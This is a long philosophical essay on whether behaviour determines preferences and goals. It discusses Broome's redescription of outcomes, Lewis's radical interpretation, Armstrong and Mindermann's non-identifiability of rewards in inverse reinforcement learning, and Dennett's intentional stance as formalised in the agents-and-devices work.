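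The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go would be cowardly. If cowardice really makes staying at home worse, Maurice can count staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a separate outcome. Herb presumably can't split Fiat into two outcomes, because the return on a share doesn't depend on what else he could have bought.

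To apply this restriction, someone must first decide which preferences are rational, which many decision theorists had hoped to avoid. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes them as moderate followers of David Hume. They hold that no single preference is irrational, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but that some combinations of preferences are. They can't accept Broome's rule, because it condemns particular preferences. If they reject it without replacing it, they have to count Herb as rational, along with everybody else. Broome concluded that the moderate position cannot be sustained.

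Even people who accept the rule may find it hard to apply. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly after turning down the chance to visit them. If feeling silly justifies a separate outcome, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred doesn't. Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others.

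James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate view by asking about choices that nobody could offer. Would Maurice prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering? If so, he does care about what he is turning down, and his circular choices are acceptable. Mamou objects that the question can miss the person's reason. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for her the option affected by the alternative is Rome, where knowing that she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. We can't learn this from her answer about home and mountains. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description contains everything the person cares about, and that a different theory is needed to choose the description.

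### Utility over whole histories

Outcomes can be split much more finely, until each one is a complete history of everything a person observes and does. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which, at each step, the person does what they would in fact do at that point, and 0 to every other history. Their behaviour is then certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum, so they maximise expected utility whatever they do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result for every deterministic system.

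A common argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences, like Maurice, can lose money for nothing. He is due to spend the weekend at home and pays £1 to go mountaineering instead. He pays another £1 to switch to Rome, and a third to switch back to staying at home, so he is £3 poorer and still spending the weekend at home. If his utility function covers only weekends and money, he has done badly by his own standards. But a utility function over histories can assign its highest value to this series of swaps, in which case Maurice got what he wanted most.

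We can't use such a function to predict what Maurice will do next, because we have to know what he would do before we can write the function down. The translator that made a waterfall play chess had the same defect, since it had to contain the chess program.

The axioms again rule out some patterns of choice if we fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices. With three options there are three pairs, and so eight possible patterns of strict preference, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Someone who decided by tossing coins would pass the test for transitivity three times out of four. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3,628,800 of them are rankings, so a coin-tosser would pass less than once in nine million attempts. However, if we count each option as a different outcome depending on which alternative it was offered against,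 the ten options become 90 outcomes. Any of the 35 trillion patterns then passes, because each outcome appears in only one choice.

This suggests a way to judge a redescription without first deciding what it is rational to want. "Taking the last one in front of the host" applies to biscuits and sandwiches as well as apples, and it predicts that the guest will finish the bowl when nobody else is there. Herb's description has to list his feelings about each pair of shares separately, and it doesn't predict how he will feel about the next share that comes on the market. Only the first description passes Dennett's test for a pattern, which requires a description and its exceptions to be shorter together than a full listing. The test can't establish whether the guest's manners are reasonable, or whether an exception is a special taste or a mistake. An observer who allows for mistakes needs further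 assumptions about how the person reasons.

### Utilities for language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices that language models make between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they report that more capable models appear to have more coherent values, and propose studying and reshaping those values before AI systems become too powerful to guide.

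A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a utility function fitted to its choices has to allow for chance. A standard method treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number. If a model picks outcome A over B 84% of the time, A's average utility is about one unit higher than B's, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. If it also picks B over C 84% of the time, then A should be two units above C, and the model should pick A over C about 98% of the time. If it doesn't, these utilities don't fit its choices.

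A good fit is therefore evidence of something, because the researchers decide on the outcomes before the model answers, and a model that answered at random would produce circles in a quarter of all sets of three. But the evidence is about answers to questions, and the bank machine is a reason for caution about what produces those answers. A model could give coherent answers because it has values that also guide its actions as an agent. It could also have learned from its training text how people tend to rank such outcomes, without the ranking having much influence on its actions. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the fitted utilities with what the model does when it isn't answering a questionnaire.

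Another test is to reword the questions, which raises Herb's problem again. Suppose a model prefers A to B, but prefers B to A when A is described in different words with the same meaning. If outcomes are events in the world, these preferences are inconsistent, and no utility function over those events can represent them. Treating the two wordings as different outcomes, each with its own utility, would restore consistency, as it does for Herb, but the utilities would then be about sentences and wouldn't show which events the model prefers. Broome's rule forbids this distinction, since a change of wording alone gives no reason to prefer one event to another.

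## A person whose mistakes are unknown

We worked out Nadia's utilities from her consistent choices by assuming that she chooses what she wants, but people make mistakes. Suppose Omar smokes after every meal, never smokes near children, and tells his sister he wants to quit. He may care more about the pleasure of smoking than about his health, or he may care more about his health but give in to cravings. To tell which, we would need to know how his wants lead to his actions, but we can observe only his actions.

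### Radical interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would respond to any push or sound, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how someone could investigate Karl in practice.

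We can't work out Karl's desires before his beliefs, because his behaviour depends on both. If he takes an umbrella, he may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want to look eccentric. Almost any desire fits what he does if we can choose the belief to go with it. We have the same problem working out what his words mean. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears, the word may mean "lion", but if he mistakes lions for large dogs, it may mean "dog". Davidson therefore argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together.

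Davidson and Lewis both get out of this circle with a principle of charity. The crude version is to ascribe our own beliefs and desires to Karl as far as we can. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's life so far. We should ascribe to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training, and desires that come from basic values like ours. Lewis also adds a rationalization principle, which requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does.

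*Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person differently, even if all of them applied the principle of charity. A contented smoker might decide that Omar likes smoking, while a doctor might decide that he is weak-willed. Lewis expected the complaint that charity relies on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and asked whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to interpret Karl, but it is less satisfactory if the principle is supposed to explain how physical facts alone determine what he wants.

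Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would go a long way towards determining what a person believes and wants, and both relied on a version by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that it can't. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. As with Nadia and the rain, a higher utility can therefore make up for a lower probability. So we may be unable to tell whether a woman called Karla thinks "it will snow in London this December and I will have a successful career" is more or less likely than "it will snow in Copenhagen this December and I will have a successful career". Savage's stronger axioms determine her probabilities, but they require her to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same outcome whether or not a meteorite kills everybody.

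Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl might have no answer. A compulsive thief, for example, has confused desires, and several interpretations might fit them equally well because none fits perfectly. But Lewis refused to believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had missed a principle. He called this a credo and did not argue for it.

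### Planners and rewards

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

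They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, which means knowing what Omar would do in every situation. No further experiment on his behaviour could therefore help. They then prove that every reward function fits every policy:

1. Take any policy π and any reward function *R*.
2. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so the pair fits.

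Omar's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to be healthy, wanting to smoke, or even wanting to be a teapot. As in Newman's objection to Russell, the match is perfect because we were free to construct one side to fit the other.

This matters to anyone who wants to help Omar, such as a robot that has to choose a policy on his behalf. The robot's regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy, both measured by Omar's true reward function. If the best policy is worth 10 under some reward function *R*, the worst 0 and the robot's 7, its regret is 3. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the worst policy becomes the best, still worth 0, and the robot's is worth −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever policy the robot chooses, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

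Omar's behaviour is consistent with both *R* and its reverse, and we can choose *R* so that the gap between the best and worst policies is as wide as possible. So whatever policy the robot adopts, it has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function that fits Omar's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The bound concerns the worst case, which we might hope to show is unlikely.

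### Three accounts of a smoker

The natural way to do that is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann use description length to measure simplicity, and argue that this doesn't help. They construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy. Applied to Omar, they are:

| Omar is | His reward function | His planner |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent | 0 for every act | does what Omar does, whatever the rewards |
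| a perfect pursuer | 1 for whatever Omar would do, 0 for anything else | picks the act with the highest immediate reward |
| a perfect failure | −1 for whatever Omar would do, 0 for anything else | picks the act with the lowest immediate reward |

After lunch, Omar lights a cigarette. If he is indifferent, he cares about nothing and lights it because he is built to, which amounts to a mechanical description of him. If he is a perfect pursuer, he makes the best possible choice, as Maurice did under a utility function built from Maurice's own behaviour. If he is a perfect failure, lighting it is worth −1 to him, and he lights it because he always does what he least wants.

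The robot should treat these three men differently. It can neither help nor harm the indifferent Omar. It should let the perfect pursuer smoke. The perfect failure wants the opposite of everything he does, so the robot should take his cigarettes away after lunch and make him smoke near children.

All three pairs have short descriptions compared with other pairs that fit, because we can build them from any pair that fits Omar, however sensible. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives his policy. We get the indifferent Omar by adding to the policy a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore rewards. We get the perfect pursuer by adding instead a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy selects, and a search for the highest reward. The perfect failure needs the same additions as the perfect pursuer, plus two minus signs. Each of these operations takes only a few lines in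 an ordinary programming language.

So if the shortest pair that fits Omar takes a million bits to describe, and the operations take at most 300, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,300 bits. A sensible pair can be at most 300 bits shorter than an absurd one, but it could be longer by any amount.

We can also reverse the signs in a sensible pair. Define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying it to the reversed reward function gives

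−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the sensible account is that Omar wants a long life but gives too little weight to the future. The reversed account is that he wants a short life but confuses good with bad and then gives too little weight to the future. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and their descriptions differ by a few symbols.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much, because the indifferent Omar takes no longer to run than his policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it would still allow a pair that makes Omar indifferent in some situations and a perfect pursuer in the rest.

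### How much simplicity can establish

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, provided that the programming language is reasonable. They call a language reasonable if the operations above are short in it, and leave how short to intuition. The condition is necessary because someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Omar and every other account takes billions of symbols. The fixed limit on how much a change of language can alter description lengths doesn't rule out such a language, because that limit can be as large as we like.

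The sensible account would be shorter in a language with basic words for health, craving and weakness of will, but whoever chose those words would already have decided what people want and how they fail to get it. Lewis thought that nature determines the right vocabulary, so he would have needed cravings and values to be more natural than the classes in the absurd accounts. They probably are, but it is less clear that "wants a long life" is more natural than "wants a short life".

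Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones. They give three reasons. The first is that human irrationality is complicated. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and a full account of a person would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a sensible pair must contain choices that the policy doesn't determine. The third is that people have looked for a simple way to separate desires from mistakes for thousands of years without finding one.

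None of these reasons is decisive. Omar's policy already includes his willingness to overpay for chocolate, so any description of the policy has to be complicated too. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. A short program that prints a million digits of π contains a formula that nobody could read off the digits, yet it is far shorter than the digits themselves.

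The argument may also prove too much, because we could use the same trick on physics. We could replace the ordinary laws and initial conditions with an empty initial state and a law that specifies the entire history of the universe. Few people conclude from this that physicists can't rely on simplicity. The usual laws and initial conditions are plausibly the shortest way to generate the history, so even the shortest statement of the replacement law would have to include them, and would be slightly longer.

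A slight difference in length may be enough. The usual way of turning description lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit, so a reversed Omar who takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. But changing the programming language could easily reverse a ten-bit difference. There is also less reason to expect the sensible account of Omar to be the shortest. The shortest description of his behaviour would presumably describe how his brain works, and his brain may not have separate parts for what he wants and for the mistakes he makes. The conjecture is plausible, but the case for it is much weaker than the proof about the absurd pairs.

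### Speech, brains and normative assumptions

Asking Omar what he wants, as most people would, does not rule out the absurd accounts, because his policy includes everything he says. He has already told his sister that he wants to give up, but the perfect pursuer gets a reward of 1 for saying those words to her at that moment. To treat the words as a report of what he wants, we need another principle, such as Lewis's principle of truthfulness, which requires people to try to say what is true in their own language. That principle is reasonable, though people also deceive themselves about what they want.

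Omar's brain is more promising, because the proof concerns only his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may have the opposite goal in this hand, to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

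If Alice were a program, we could look inside. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above a half, seems to want money. One that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below a half, seems to want Bob. But we have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the variables in a brain, so we would first have to map its states onto estimates and goals, which raises the same difficulties as the rock and the logic gate.

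Even with a correct mapping, we would still have a choice to make. Suppose neuroscientists found the circuit that produces Omar's craving. The scan would look the same whether we counted the craving as something he wants or as something that stops him from getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that settle such questions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't be derived from observation. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

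Lewis could accept almost all of this. He would say that the missing assumptions are among the platitudes that define words like "desire", so Omar's physical state does determine what he wants once we have listed all the platitudes. The disagreement is about whether the list would ever be complete enough to classify the craving. If competent speakers who knew everything about Omar's brain still disagreed about how to classify it, it would be hard to argue that the meaning of "desire" settles the question.

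### Assuming that people are roughly rational

In practice, researchers who infer rewards usually assume a planner. In one popular model, Boltzmann rationality, people choose better acts more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an act *a* in a situation *s* is proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the total value of the act, including later rewards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and Omar smokes after 80% of his meals, smoking is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more to him than not smoking.

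This excludes the perfect failure but still doesn't yield a unique reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists have dealt with this problem. They note that we can always set the reward for an act equal to the logarithm of its probability. Smoking then gets ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and not smoking gets ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, which fits Omar perfectly. This is the perfect pursuer, adapted to someone who doesn't always do the same thing.

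*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes exactly how much freedom is left in the reward when we know the person's environment and how much they care about the future. We can assign any number Φ(*s*) to each situation *s* and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 outdoors and 0 indoors. Omar then gets an extra 9 for stepping outside and loses 10 when he comes back in. If he comes back one step later, the loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the additions cancel. They also cancel if he stays out longer, because he loses 1 for each further step outdoors.

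These additions are harmless as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under Boltzmann rationality the remaining reward functions all rank policies the same way in the original environment. But if we use the inferred reward function to plan for someone whose discount factor is 0.95, the same trip outside is worth 9 − 9.5 = −0.5. If Φ were ten million outdoors, the additions would still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.95 the trip would be worth −500,000. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny change in the discount factor, or in how the environment responds to actions, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

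Economists often remove the freedom by assuming they know the reward for one act in each situation, such as doing nothing. They can then calculate the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly even though its rewards and its predictions about new circumstances are wrong. Sometimes we know what people want and can infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and worked out from their serves how the players thought each serve direction would affect their chances.

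The choices of less orderly planners can be explained in more ways. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who pay limited attention and lean towards a default. The log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in reward, multiplied by attention, plus the pull of the default. Suppose Omar takes a cigarette over nicotine gum 80% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.39. The cigarette might be worth 2 more to him, with attention at 0.5 and a default pull of 0.39 towards the cigarette. Or the gum might be worth 1 more, with attention at 1 and a default pull of 2.39 towards the cigarette. Neither more observations of the same kind nor a larger model can separate these explanations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if all we know about someone is that they eventually learn to do well, we can infer their favourite act in each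 situation but not how they rank the others.

Extra data can help once we know what kind of mistake to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who discount bad news about what they already believe. Passive observation can't reveal their preferences, but a series of trials with no reward can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers comparisons between an AI system's answers, which can't determine the average and spread of each answer's ratings because doubling all the averages and spreads changes no comparison. Asking how often each answer exceeds two fixed standards determines both. Neither result conflicts with the proof about planners. An observer who knows Omar's whole policy already knows how every such experiment would turn out, and the experiments are informative because we assume a model of his mistakes.

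### When the assumed mistakes are the wrong ones

Every model of human error is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one can do. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that the worst possible small bias can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. They also prove that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single reward function that best fits the data, which real problems rarely have.

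Skalse and Abate also work out which errors we can make in the usual models and still get correct results. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we can misjudge how noisy someone is and still rank policies correctly, but we can't make any other kind of error. We can still find the best policy if the person's most likely act in every situation is the best one. Omar fails even this weaker condition if smoking after lunch is a mistake, because he usually does it. The model would count an occasional lapse as noise, but it counts a habit like his as a preference.

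*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person in a grid who can see only a few steps ahead. The person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. In these simulations, using the wrong model harmed the observer's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knew how a person was irrational could sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person.

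A mistake about someone's options can be just as misleading. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly assess the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. An ordinary misunderstanding can therefore produce something like the reversed Omar, without anyone proposing a perverse planner.

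*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. For Omar, this might mean leaving his cigarettes alone but also giving him gum. But the method needs a limited set of candidates. If we allow every planner, every reward function fits, and even the most cautious robot can't guarantee that its regret will be less than half of the greatest possible regret.

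## A stone, a thermostat and a moving triangle

All but one of the accounts of Omar assumed that he wants something. With a stone or a thermostat, we have to decide whether to attribute wants to it at all. Dennett says this depends on how much doing so helps us predict or describe the thing's behaviour. Computer scientists have since turned his answer into scoring formulas.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose path we can calculate from gravity and friction. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what its makers intended. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example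 of a motel alarm clock, which a traveller can set and rely on without caring what controls its speed. From the intentional stance, we use the thing's supposed beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* notes that predicting the computer's behaviour from its physical state would be possible in principle, but an enormous task.

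The design stance takes less work than the physical stance, and the intentional stance takes even less, but both add a risk of wrong predictions. A dropped clock may fail to ring, and a weak chess program may overlook the queen. Intentional predictions can also be vague. Dennett says that in chess they usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

He illustrates the savings with the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and applying it to every cell predicts the future perfectly. But some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, and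 an eater can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Someone who knows this can predict what a glider will do without working out each cell, as long as no debris gets in the way.

Gliders and eaters can also serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer of about ten trillion cells, which could play chess. To predict its next move cell by cell, we would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If we knew which gliders stood for which moves, we could instead predict its move by looking for a good one.

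### Patterns and the people who see them

This saving is why Dennett counts a pattern as real whenever its description is shorter than a full listing of the data. He printed his picture of black bars six times with different amounts of random error, ranging from 1% to 50% of the dots according to a summary of an anthology by Bedau and Humphreys. Identifying one wrong dot among 900 takes about ten bits. At 1%, the nine wrong dots take about 90 bits, so the description is much shorter than the full 900 bits. At 10% there are ninety wrong dots, and identifying them one by one takes about as many bits as the full listing. A more efficient code describes the errors in about 420 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%, so the bars are still a real pattern in those pictures. At 50% no code saves anything, and Dennett concludes that the bars are no longer there, although the same program printed them.

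One objection is that this approach makes minds depend on observers. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett says that we decide on pragmatic grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs. On that view, anything counts if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it is rational. But usefulness depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in a chess player's body would not need to attribute beliefs to the player, and it would be odd if the player had beliefs for us but not for that being.

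In *Real Patterns*, Dennett replies that patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, so the calculating being would predict every move correctly and still miss a pattern. He also thinks we can tell real patterns from imaginary ones by betting on them. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. When we predict what other people will do from their beliefs and desires, we do far better than chance.

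Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points with an exact definition but no physical parts. An exact definition isn't enough, because the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost also has one, and nobody can predict anything with it. He doesn't require a matching structure inside the believer either, just as the design of a bird's wing follows aerodynamic principles that are not written anywhere in the bird.

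The reply answers whether there is a pattern, but not which pattern to choose when there are several. Dennett accepts that the choice between Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella is up to the observer. The reply also doesn't explain when a pattern is a goal. Newton's laws give a very short description of a falling stone's path without referring to goals. To justify saying that the stone wants something, we would have to show that a description in terms of goals does better than one without them.

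In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests that attributing a goal to a system might add something when the goal unites different activities. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and a purely physiological account probably wouldn't reveal anything that these activities share and other activities lack. What they share is that the animal is looking for food. A simple thermostat controls the temperature in only one way, so there is nothing for a goal to unite.

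### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws directly. For a thermostat, "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network in the Go program AlphaGo that picks good moves without looking ahead is simpler to describe by its goal, winning at Go, than by the huge list of numbers that defines it as a device.

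The calculation starts by giving "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities on the system's behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves one cell at a time around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device chooses its move from two facts: what is in the cell ahead and which way it moved last. These facts can combine in 24 ways, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each combination, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent wants one of the four balloons and makes the best move towards it, but errs a certain proportion of the time.

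The observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes, so the calculation averages over every rate from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes nine moves in a row, each the only best move towards the same balloon. The average probability of this is ∫(1 − ε)⁹ dε = 1/10, where ε is the mistake rate. Each balloon starts with a probability of 1/4, so the agent hypothesis gives these nine moves a probability of at least 1/40. Guessing at random gives them only (1/4)⁹, or 1 in 262,144.

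The device hypothesis predicts the triangle's moves well if the triangle repeats itself. Under this hypothesis, each move has a probability of 1/4 when the triangle first meets a combination of facts. If the triangle makes the same move every time it meets that combination, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

The results are easier to read as negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 1/40 becomes 3.7 and one of 1/262,144 becomes 12.5, so lower is better.

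| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Guessing every move would score 34.7 for the circling triangle, so describing it as an agent predicts its moves worse than guessing does. The triangle that goes straight to a balloon is about 940 times more likely under the agent hypothesis. Even the slow triangle counts as an agent, because it is hard to reach that balloon by following a simple rule. For the random triangle, guessing scores 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that it is a device, because it considers only agents and devices.

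In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The device scores 64.49, an agent that has to keep the same goal scores 92.14, and an agent that may switch goals scores 30.30. The odds are therefore about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device if switches are ruled out, and about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if they are allowed. Allowing switches is reasonable, since people change their minds, and Orseau and colleagues make them less likely as time goes on. But the observer has to decide whether to allow them, and in this run that decision changes the triangle's classification from almost certainly a device to almost certainly an agent.

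The result also depends on which devices we compare with agents. The devices in the grid can't plan a route, so the comparison favours agents whenever a route needs planning. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that allows every rule a computer could follow, with the usual penalty for length. One such rule is a program that finds the shortest route to a balloon. If the route-finding part takes 300 bits, we can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding 300 bits. The indifferent Omar was a device of this kind. However long we watch, the agent description can never be more than 300 bits ahead, and it gets this lead only because the calculation doesn't count the length of the route-finding program for agents. A 300-bit lead would still amount to near certainty, so the result can depend on whether we count that length.

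One could also count running time, which would penalize devices for planning. Agents would still plan without penalty, so Orseau and colleagues worry that everything might then look like an agent. They suggest handicapping agents, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. They accept that the result is subjective and say it should reflect what the observer already knows and assumes.

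### A goal for every deterministic system

The grid example allows the triangle only four goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) allows any goal and any beliefs. To interpret a system, we choose an environment that it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. Under this interpretation, the system behaves like a perfectly rational agent if nothing else it could do would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

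One might hope to exclude trivial goals, such as a reward of zero for everything, by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy meets this requirement for some combination of environment and goal. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same output after the same history. The proof works for the circling triangle as well as for anything else:

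1. Take the triangle's policy, which is to keep circling.
2. Imagine an environment that sends the triangle random inputs and gives it a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as it has followed this policy so far.
3. If it ever does anything else, it can never succeed from then on.
4. A triangle that keeps circling has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of having had no success after *n* steps. This shrinks towards zero, so the triangle is certain to succeed eventually.
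5. Any other policy might depart from the circle before the first success, and would then fail for good. So only circling gives a success probability of 1.

Circling can be better than the alternatives by only a tiny margin. A triangle that circles for nine steps and leaves on the tenth fails with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, but circling forever is still the only policy that never fails. The imagined environment is only where we say the triangle believes it is, so the real environment doesn't have to resemble it. A stone that never moves can likewise be an agent that believes moving would ruin everything.

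A policy that sometimes tosses a coin is a mixture of deterministic policies. Its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well or better. The only exceptions arise when we limit the policies we compare. For example, a driver with no memory who has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits does best by leaving at each exit with a fixed probability of 1/2, which gives a 1/4 chance of passing the first exit and taking the second.

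McGregor and colleagues call the theorem, in a sense, a no-go result. The policies that are uniquely best for some goal are exactly the deterministic ones, and determinism is hardly what we mean by agency, so being uniquely best for a goal is not a special kind of behaviour that lets us recognise agents from outside. They say this challenges the comparison between agents and devices, which assumes that the two classes differ.

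Requiring an agent to also change its beliefs sensibly as it learns more doesn't exclude the circling triangle, because we can always update the beliefs we ascribe to an optimal policy by Bayes' rule, provided we also assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. That assumption can be reasonable. For example, if you send a friend two letters and only care that at least one arrives, you should write the second as if the first got lost, because if the first arrived, the second makes no difference.

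McGregor and colleagues suspect that it is rarely if ever useful to explain real behaviour by attributing to a system the belief that any other behaviour would be fatal. Their theorem establishes which interpretations are consistent, but they cannot yet say which are better. They think the limits on what real systems can remember and compute may determine this. Their interpretations are also too coarse to capture everything we mean by belief. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although the two beliefs are true in exactly the same situations. To tell these beliefs apart, we would have to look at how the person works things out, including their delays and mistakes.

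### What compression rules out

Compression does rule out the interpretation that the circling triangle fears ruin. Like the account of Omar as a perfect pursuer, this interpretation contains the policy it is supposed to explain, so it takes longer to describe than a device that simply follows the policy. The same is true of any interpretation constructed this way, whether of the stone or of any other deterministic system. Such an interpretation also predicts no better than the device, for the same reason as Maurice's utility function over histories.

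Compression couldn't identify what Omar wants because the competing accounts were all about the same length. Here we only need it to show that a goal adds nothing to a mechanical description, which is easier. So although McGregor and colleagues' theorem refutes the idea that being optimal for something is enough to make a system an agent, it doesn't refute tests like the one in the grid.

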